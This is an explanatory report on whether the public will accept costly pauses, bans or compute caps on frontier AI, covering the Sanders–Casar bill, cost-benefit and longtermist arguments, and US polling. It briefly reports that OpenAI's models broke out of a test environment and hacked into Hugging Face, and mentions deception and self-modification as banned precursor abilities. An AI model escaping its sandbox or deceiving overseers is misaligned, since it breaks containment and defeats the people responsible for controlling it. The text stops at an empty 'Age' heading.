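# Public acceptance of costly limits on advanced AI that mainly protect future people

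## What limits are proposed, what would they cost, and what counts as accepting them?

Costly limits on advanced AI are laws that would slow, cap or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems. Their costs would begin soon after they took effect, but much of the benefit, if supporters have judged the danger correctly, would go to people who live later, many of them not yet born. Opinion polls, elections and legislation each provide part of the evidence on whether voters and their representatives will agree to that exchange and stand by it.

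*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the largest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these systems by using computers to adjust their internal numbers, through an enormous number of arithmetic operations, until they handle text, code and other tasks well. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI system that surpasses human ability across nearly all mental tasks, though *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of it. Some people want it because they expect breakthroughs in science and medicine, while others fear it because they expect humans to lose control of it, which could lead to extinction. That fear became less abstract in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging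 Face, an AI development platform, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

### Kinds of limit

Some arrangements are not binding. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, according to earlier statements quoted in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

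The lightest rule with legal force is a *reporting duty*, which requires developers to disclose information such as test results or serious incidents but lets them continue their work. *Mandatory standards* go further by requiring developers to meet safety and security duties while development continues. Scripps News describes two bipartisan bills in the House of Representatives that fit this category. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. This power to intervene puts the bill near the strict end of the category, because it presumably includes the power to stop a model.

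A *cap on computing power* would ban training any system with more than a set number of operations, while allowing work below that limit. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Barnett (2026) explains that the cap targets training because it is easier to detect. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a handful can run the finished model, so a government is far more likely to find the training than the use.

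A *pause*, or moratorium, ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met, while a *ban* has no planned end. Campaigners do not always use the words this way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement, which Roussel and colleagues quote, describes a pause by these definitions because it names conditions for lifting the prohibition.

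A U.S. Senate bill of March 2026, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt the building of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. It does not fit on this scale because it would leave training in existing data centres legal. A voter may also favour it because of a nearby building site, without having any view on superintelligence.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

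The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a ban with a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

The ban would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted (Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or AI capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. The pause would start at once and apply to "advanced" AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the threshold as 10^25 operations in training. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed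 and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and federal approval before it released a model.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", meaning that a court or regulator could force them to dissolve permanently (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence.

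The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The first summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could *match* or exceed human performance across a *broad range* of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Systems already on sale in September 2026 arguably met that test. The later wording, "exceeds" and "most domains", sets a higher bar. The numerical threshold is also open to dispute. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial legislative tracker, another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders and Casar figure. So two people who favour "the ban" or "the pause" may favour quite different laws.

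A ban sounds harsher than a pause, but in this bill the pause would probably cost more at first. Superintelligence does not exist, and a ban on it alone would end few current projects. The pause would stop work that companies are paying for now. (The prohibitions do reach nearer than the title suggests. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include "precursor" abilities such as deceiving humans or modifying the system's own functions, and a strict regulator might find some of those in existing models.)

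The pause also has no fixed end date. Its length depends on how quickly the government can staff a cabinet department and write rules, and the current president opposes the idea. He could presumably lengthen the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by approving minimal rules. People deciding today whether to support the bill therefore can't tell whether it means six months without new frontier models or several years. Casar said of existing products, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), which describes the bill as still in committee, also expects slower releases of new tools rather than the loss of old ones.

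### Costs, and who bears them

| Cost | Who bears it | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Lost investment and jobs | AI developers, their staff and shareholders; chip makers and data-centre builders | At once |
| Enforcement | Taxpayers, owners of AI chips, AI researchers | At once, and probably rising |
| Slower releases of new products | Consumers and businesses that would have used them | Within months |
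| Slower economic growth | Most workers and savers, in small amounts each | Over several years |
| Delayed medicine and science | Patients, some of them not yet born | Mostly years later |
| Lost ground to China | The whole country | Years later, if China carries on |

Reliable cost estimates are hard to find for any of these proposals. The sponsors put the companies' investment at hundreds of billions of dollars, but that is the amount at stake, not the loss. A pause on training would leave the data centres standing, and Barnett's version of a cap would let companies keep running existing models in them. Investors would lose the expected return on larger models, which nobody knows. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that the data-centre moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce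 bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The coalition's members would lose business under that bill, and its warning is about construction, so it only partly applies to a pause on training.

It is harder to say when the harm from delayed medicine would fall. Casar spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A pause would delay a given treatment if researchers need a general system above the 10^25 line to find it, but not necessarily if a smaller or more specialised system, such as a narrow model trained on biological data, is enough. Any delay would hurt patients who fall ill some years from now. They cannot organise against the law when it passes because they do not yet know they will be affected. In this they resemble the future people the law is meant to protect, so the usual description of such limits, as burdens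 now for benefits later, is only roughly right.

Opponents most readily object that limits would help China. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a US-only moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Trump made a similar point at the United Nations in September 2026, saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a domestic pause without an international agreement.

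Roussel and colleagues model this worry as a game between two states, each of which either races or pauses. The result depends on four quantities:

- the gap in capability between the front-runner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage *W*, which runs from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes all);
- the cost *C* of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1;
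- uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and when.

They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. By a rough calculation, simpler than their own model, a catastrophe with *C* = 2 then has an expected loss of 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, well below the value of a safe win. With *C* = 10, the expected loss is 1.5, which is more than a safe win is worth. If both governments fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race. If *C* is high enough, each has reason to pause whatever the other does. In some cases between these extremes, each would pause if it trusted the other; in others, the government that is ahead pauses while the one behind races to overtake it. American opponents of a unilateral pause have something like this last case in mind.

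The model does not establish which case describes the real United States and China. The 15% is the modellers' reading of expert surveys, their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. But in the model, how much ground the United States would lose by accepting limits depends on how China responds, so a survey question cannot simply state the loss as a fixed amount.

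Supporters of a limit tend to mention enforcement least among its burdens, but Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraint, is unusually frank about it. A workable cap would require the authorities to gather every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, check that nobody uses them for forbidden training, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. To enforce the research restrictions, they might have to interview researchers regularly about their work. Rival states would also have to accept inspection.

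The burden would also grow. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A system that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 a year from now at the slowest rate, and less than 2 × 10^23 at the fastest. Both figures are below the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller users, or slow the research itself. If states did not trust the monitoring, the last resort would be to switch the chips off in front of foreign inspectors, and people would then lose the use of existing models as well. The bill's published summaries do not describe all these measures, though chartered companies would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities.

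### What counts as acceptance

*Support* is a favourable answer to a survey question. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of likely voters backed the Sanders and Casar plan and 25% opposed it when the firm Data for Progress described it to them in September 2026. *Acceptance* is support that holds when people are told the cost, and that shows in votes and lasting laws. Getting from support to acceptance takes four steps, and a proposal can fail at any of them.

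The first is support in a survey. How reliable a result is depends on who answered. Many online polls use an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for a small reward. Because they are not a random sample of the population, the pollster weights their answers so that the sample matches the country on traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured. For example, if people who sign up for online surveys are unusually comfortable with technology, the poll will give a wrong estimate of opinion on AI even if its age groups match the country's exactly.

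The next kind of acceptance is support for a limit when its cost is stated. A *forced choice* question can test this by making respondents pick between two options, such as a pause that delays new medicines and no pause. This prevents people from approving of everything, but it also makes people with no opinion choose an answer, and wording one option more attractively can change the result.

A *conjoint experiment* is more informative. Respondents compare pairs of policies whose features the researcher varies at random, such as how long a pause lasts, how much it adds to household bills, and whether China joins. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that respondents choose 58% of the policies in which China joins and 42% of those in which it does not. Because China's participation varies at random, the 16-point difference estimates its effect, averaged over the other features. In the same way,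 the researcher can see which costs reduce support without asking people to explain their choices. But people may accept hypothetical bills more readily than real ones.

The third step is a vote on the limit, by citizens in a referendum or election or by legislators on a bill. *Salience*, or how much an issue affects a person's vote compared with other issues, matters at this step. Even if seven in ten voters favour a pause, a legislator can oppose it at little risk when almost all of them choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. Companies that would lose money from the pause have a strong reason to treat it as their main issue.

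Finally, the law has to survive events such as the first job losses, a change of government, or a rival's announcement of a more powerful model. Many policies still do some good if a later government repeals them, but a limit on dangerous AI may not. Barnett argues that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, it could be infeasible to prove to other states that every copy is gone. If that is right, a limit that lapses after ten years may leave later generations with little of the protection that earlier ones made sacrifices to provide.

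## How much of the case for such limits depends on people not yet born?

If advanced AI killed everyone within the next decade or two, most of the dead would be people who are alive today, so governments have a reason to prevent it even without considering later generations. Economists can roughly estimate what prevention is worth to people alive today with the method U.S. agencies already use for road safety and air pollution. Only the part of a limit's cost above that amount needs to be justified by concern for people not yet born.

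### What the living would pay for their own safety

The method starts from the *value of a statistical life*, which governments use to put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. U.S. agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. In 2021 the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

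Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give the average American about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The paper then proposes a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research.

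Shulman and Thornley assume the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 lives, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest official value of $7 million each. They then discount this at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate that agencies use, and get $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefit to them alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the package's cost.

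The least secure number is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit our evidence about this one and arguing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely. By their own cautious figures, though, the package's costs to people alive today would exceed its benefits to them if the true cut were below about 0.08 points. At most $10 billion of the money would go to AI, all for work on safety and governance. Their calculation supports funding that work, but it doesn't show whether stopping AI development would pass the same cost-benefit test.

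Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, does the calculation for AI alone in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025). He values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per person, about $85,000, because what is at risk is the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger would strike at some point in the next twenty years, people could spread the payment over that period at around 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was about 0.3%.

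The $100,000 is what removing the whole risk would be worth. How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys, which Jones puts into one equation:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

- *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk;
- *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%;
- *δ* is the risk of extinction;
- *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180).

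If all three factors take values he considers low, the country should spend 1.8% of GDP (0.01 × 1% × 180).

Jones's fuller model assumes a one-off 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If future generations get no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The figure rises to 29.5% when Jones adds as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the average remaining life today. The interests of the living alone would therefore justify more than half of the higher amount.

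Jones acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. When he drew the assumptions at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2%, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

The $10 million figure is also a problem because it comes from choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times greater. People have only so much money, so they cannot keep paying the same rate for ever larger reductions. This is less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley, whose 0.055 percentage points is about 1 in 1,800. Jones also assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer, so his figures leave out the benefits that a pause would delay.

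### The sum for a limit on AI

A limit that reduced the risk of all 340 million Americans dying by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 expected lives. At $10 million per life, that would be worth $3.4 trillion, without counting anyone not yet born.

| Cut in the chance that all Americans die | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million each | Value per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 34,000 | $340 billion | $1,000 |
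| 0.1 points | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion | $10,000 |
| 1 point | 3.4 million | $34 trillion | $100,000 |

The amount in the last row is more than the country's annual output (about $29 trillion on Jones's figures), so it is best read as "a very large amount".

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limit leaves GDP 1% lower than it would otherwise have been for ten years. That costs about $2.9 trillion, and the living get their money's worth. If GDP is 2% lower, the cost is about $5.8 trillion, and Americans alive today would be paying the last $2.4 trillion for future people alone. (Strictly, for future people and foreigners. This sum leaves out everyone living abroad, though they would share the benefit.)

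Ord's estimate of 10% over a century works out at about 1% per decade, so to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a limit would have to remove a tenth of the decade's danger from AI. People who think extinction is much more likely than Ord did will find a reduction of this size easy to believe. Those who expect China to keep developing advanced AI regardless may think a limit wouldn't reduce the danger at all, or would add to it.

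The duration of the protection matters just as much. The $10 million is the value of the rest of a life, about 40 years on average. If a two-year pause ended with no progress on safety and the same catastrophe followed, each victim would have gained two years, worth roughly $500,000 by simple proportion. People alive today get the full value only if the pause leaves AI safer after it ends.

The further off people think the danger is, the more the case for adopting costly limits now depends on people not yet born. Today's Americans have most of the stake in preventing a catastrophe in 2035, but far less in preventing one in 2076, when a person who is now 40 would be 90.

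Living people may not press for a limit even when its benefits to them exceed its costs. Shulman and Thornley point out that working for a safer world is in few people's interest, even though many would benefit from one, because a campaigner bears a large share of the costs and gets a small share of the benefits.

### What delay would cost the living

The sum above counts only money, and leaves out the people who might die waiting for medicine that advanced AI could provide.

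Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the dangers of such systems, now makes this case at length. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a *person-affecting* perspective, which means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could develop medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

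(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the medicine. If it added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the same sum would put the threshold at 33%.

A high threshold for "now or never" doesn't mean that now is best, since safety work might lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

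(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where *m₀* is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years. Starting from 20%, it is eight months, and from 15% there is no reason to wait at all.

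The model's annual death rate of 2.5% looks too high for a short pause. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people are young or middle-aged, so their deaths come later. Using that rate in the formula would mean waiting until the risk falls to about 6%, which would take around eleven years from a starting point of 20%. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged. Even so, Bostrom's own reasoning seems to allow a much longer pause than his simplest model suggests.

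His more detailed models often favour a late pause of some months or a few years, once developers have a system capable of general human-level work and can test it. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would begin at once, which on his view is probably too early. He also finds that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

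In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that none of this implies any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work to less careful countries or becoming a permanent ban. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, still counts the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. On the forum LessWrong, one person complained that people would quote the paper in favour of speeding up, even though its calculation has almost no relevance to policy. Someone defending the paper replied that the person-affecting stance may be one part of a more plausible view, and is not the correct stance all things considered.

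A weakness of the 97% figure is that it relies on average years of life. By that measure, a deal in which 96% of people certainly die and the other 4% live for 1,400 years would also be worth taking, because the average is 56 years (0.04 × 1,400), more than the baseline of 40, though hardly anyone would vote for it. Bostrom partly answers this objection with models in which extra years are worth less to people who already have many, and in these models the best choice is to wait longer.

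Other economists reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds that a planner who cares about long-run human welfare and is realistically averse to risk would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if that risk could not be eliminated. The result reverses if the benefits of growing wealth have no upper limit, because an enormous gain can then outweigh a real chance of extinction.

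Anyone who expects advanced AI to deliver the medicine Bostrom describes should therefore expect a very long delay to hurt people alive now, unless the risk from AI is extremely high. The case for a permanent ban would then rest mainly on the interests of future people. People who doubt that AI will deliver this medicine, or who think narrower AI systems could provide it, can still defend a ban for the sake of people alive now.

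### What future generations would add

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that in the most important decisions people face today, the effects on the far future matter most. In Shulman and Thornley's summary, the best-known argument is that the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better than one with fewer. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the future.

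Suppose 10 trillion people will live if humanity survives, and a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. Among Americans alive today, the policy would save 340 lives in expectation, worth $3.4 billion at $10 million per life. Counting future people at the same rate, it would save 10 million lives, worth $100 trillion, which is more than three years of American economic output.

Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much. A government that followed it would cut Social Security, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It might also pay researchers large salaries to stay out of fields that posed even a very small danger. They call such a programme democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and keep it. They cite no poll or experiment for this. They are surely right that voters would not accept abolishing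 pensions, but a two-year pause on the largest AI models is a much smaller demand, and whether voters would accept that is a separate question.

They also argue that governments lose little by adopting only the precautions that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the cheapest precautions provide most of the benefit. In their example, a pathogen causes an existential catastrophe only if it escapes (a 10% chance) and then spreads out of control (another 10%), so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Halving the other as well cuts it by only 0.25 more, so each new precaution is worth less than the last.

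For AI, this reasoning depends on whether the cheap precautions work. If research can make superintelligence safe in time, a costly pause adds little. Many supporters of a ban believe it can't. If they are right, the cheap measures leave most of the danger in place, so a pause keeps most of its value. People could therefore disagree about a pause even if they agree entirely about future generations.

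A longtermist might accept all this and still ask why a government should stop at what present voters will pay, if so many lives depend on it. One answer is that no one may impose such heavy burdens on living people without their consent. Shulman and Thornley come close to this answer when they say that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. They want longtermists to commit to doing so in politics, partly because other people might otherwise fear and exclude them.

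The consent objection has to mean consent through elections and legislatures, because requiring every person to agree would rule out most taxes. It also counts against the developers, since the public never agreed to run the risk that their systems create. The objection is strongest against costs above the $3.4 trillion in the earlier example, because below that sum people alive today, as a group, are paying for their own safety. Individuals could still object. An engineer who lost her job because of a pause would lose far more than $10,000, and a 90-year-old man would gain far less than 40 more years of life.

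### How much people say they care

Voters may want to pay to protect future people. Shulman and Thornley call this *altruistic willingness to pay* and argue that governments should include it in cost-benefit analysis. The Justice Department set some precedent when it assessed a rule on wheelchair access and counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay for it.

Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save few people alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would hardly fund it. But if each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. They expect longtermist arguments to raise that willingness, as environmentalists did for their own cause over six decades. (Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) have tested whether appeals to responsibility for future generations widen people's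 moral concern.)

A costly limit on AI would require much more than the $5. The extra $2.4 trillion in the earlier example comes to about $700 per American per year for ten years, or 140 times as much.

Psychologists have measured how many people might feel that strongly. *Longtermism Beliefs Scale* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023) presents a questionnaire on the welfare of distant generations, developed in six studies with 4,878 participants. Scores predicted attitudes and behaviour aimed at protecting future generations from extinction. According to Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), roughly a quarter of Americans show extreme concern on this scale for both near and distant generations, though most people favour the present. If only that quarter paid the extra $2.4 trillion, each would owe about $2,800 a year.

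In *Caring for present and future generations alike* (4,032 participants), Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that high scorers valued present generations more than the general population did. That should ease the fear that high scorers would readily sacrifice their contemporaries, but valuing everyone more does not show whom they would put first when interests conflict.

Concern for future generations may also be more common than people think. Researchers writing in The Conversation (2026) describe asking one group of Americans how many future generations society and elected officials should keep in mind, and how far into the future people still deserve moral concern. Another group guessed what the average American believes. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) reports that concern was widespread and the guesses were too low. A legislator who also underestimates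 this concern might think a vote to protect future people is riskier than it is.

Lawyers and laypeople express similar views about the law. *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2023) reports wide agreement, across politics and cultures, that the law should protect the long-term future much more than it does. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal debate, the gap between the protection people want and the protection they think exists is larger for people in the far future than for any other group the surveys covered, including animals and the environment. That gap could be wide mainly because people think the far future has almost no protection now, so it does not show that they would put future people ahead of themselves.

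About 74% of legal academics agreed at least somewhat that law can help people living more than a century from now, and 41% agreed that it can help people a thousand years away, according to *Paper summary protecting future generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

People can tell a researcher that future people deserve more protection without giving anything up themselves. Hironuma and Kobayashi (2026) compared moral principles with policies across several areas in their own survey and found a persistent gap between agreeing with principles of fairness to later generations and accepting concrete measures based on them.

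## How many people say they want advanced AI slowed, paused or banned?

Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Between about half and two-thirds support pausing work on more advanced systems, depending on who asks and how. Very few want to stop AI altogether. As far as the published reports show, none of these questions told people what they would lose from a slowdown, so the answers measure support for one rather than acceptance of those losses. All of these polls are American, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

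### Too fast, slower or stopped

Headlines tend to merge three attitudes: thinking AI is moving too fast, wanting a law to slow it, and wanting to stop it. A person can hold the first without the second, and someone who wants a law to slow AI may still oppose stopping it. "Stopping AI" could mean withdrawing ChatGPT, halting next year's models, or banning the development of superintelligence.

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults how fast AI was developing in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that another 27% thought the pace was about right.

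Other pollsters have had quite different results. Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation* reports that Senator Sanders cited a Semafor and Gallup survey in May 2026 in which 70% said AI was advancing too quickly, and a Politico survey in which 44% did. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said so. The answers that pollsters offer may explain some of the difference. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody was counted as undecided, whereas a pollster who offers "not sure" will have fewer people choosing each of the other answers.

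People who say "too fast" may not be thinking about extinction, let alone later generations. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver from rural Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing jobs, including his own. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos found that 73% of adults saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would lead to human extinction.

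CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, in which the public wanted slower AI development but very few people favoured stopping it completely. More people thought the government should restrict AI than promote it, but most also thought the United States has to develop AI faster than China. Many respondents presumably want their country to slow down and stay ahead, which is possible only if China slows down too or is already well behind.

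CBS asked about AI in general, which includes products that people already use. Opposition is much broader when the question is about superintelligence. In September 2023, 63% of voters wanted regulation that would actively prevent it, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. Three years later over half of voters opposed companies building it, as Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports. (Opposing what companies do is still a step short of wanting the government to forbid it.)

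The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in the autumn of 2025. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% opposed continuing to develop "superhuman" AI under current conditions. This group was made up of 30% who wanted something like a ban, saying nobody should ever develop it, and 34% who wanted something closer to a pause, until someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% were content for development to carry on as it was, or faster.

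Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and found 68% support for the Sanders and Casar proposal. Respondents gave a single answer on the bill's ban and its pause, so the result doesn't show how many people support either one alone. Politico found 48% in favour of a pause on more advanced models, with no ban attached, and 31% preferring continued development, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

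### Since 2023

Most Americans already wanted AI slowed before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 Americans. Vox reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In the same poll, 65% supported making developers show that advanced models were safe before releasing them, and 11% opposed it.

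That April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, repeated an earlier YouGov question about pausing certain kinds of AI research. Of the 2,444 adults surveyed, about 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also found broad support for regulation, including slowing AI and banning some advanced forms of it, in a nationally representative survey from 2023.

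The difference between the 72% of 2023 and AP-NORC's 64% doesn't show that people have grown calmer, because YouGov asked what should happen to the pace of AI development and AP-NORC asked for an opinion of it. Questions that a pollster repeats word for word are a better guide to changes in opinion. Gallup and Bentley University have run the same survey for several years, and Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked twice that year whether the government does too little to regulate AI, and 65% said it did in February and March, compared with 68% in June and July. With about 1,300 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a three-point difference.

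### Party

Democrats are usually more worried than Republicans, but the gap varies a good deal by question. The ABC poll's regulation figures come from *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH's reprint of ABC's report.

| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | not given | 54% |
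| Government does too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Support for the Sanders and Casar proposal (Data for Progress) | 72% | 70% | 63% |

Some of the partisan gap on regulation may reflect opinions of the president. In the ABC poll, 92% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and people who dislike a government tend to say it does too little. But that can't explain why more than half of Republicans say a Republican administration does too little. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist there, called the relative lack of polarization "particularly striking" given how far the parties differ on almost everything else.

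Oddly, the narrowest gap in the table, nine points, is on a proposal by two left-wing politicians. Common Dreams does not give the wording of the question. If the question did not name the sponsors, some Republicans might turn against the proposal once they learned who was behind it.

Bullock and colleagues found that people who trust the government more are more likely to support both slowing AI and banning some systems, while those who trust AI companies are less likely to support either. This may be a problem for supporters of a limit, because many people who want one have little faith in the politicians who would have to run it. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of respondents trusted neither.

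### Age

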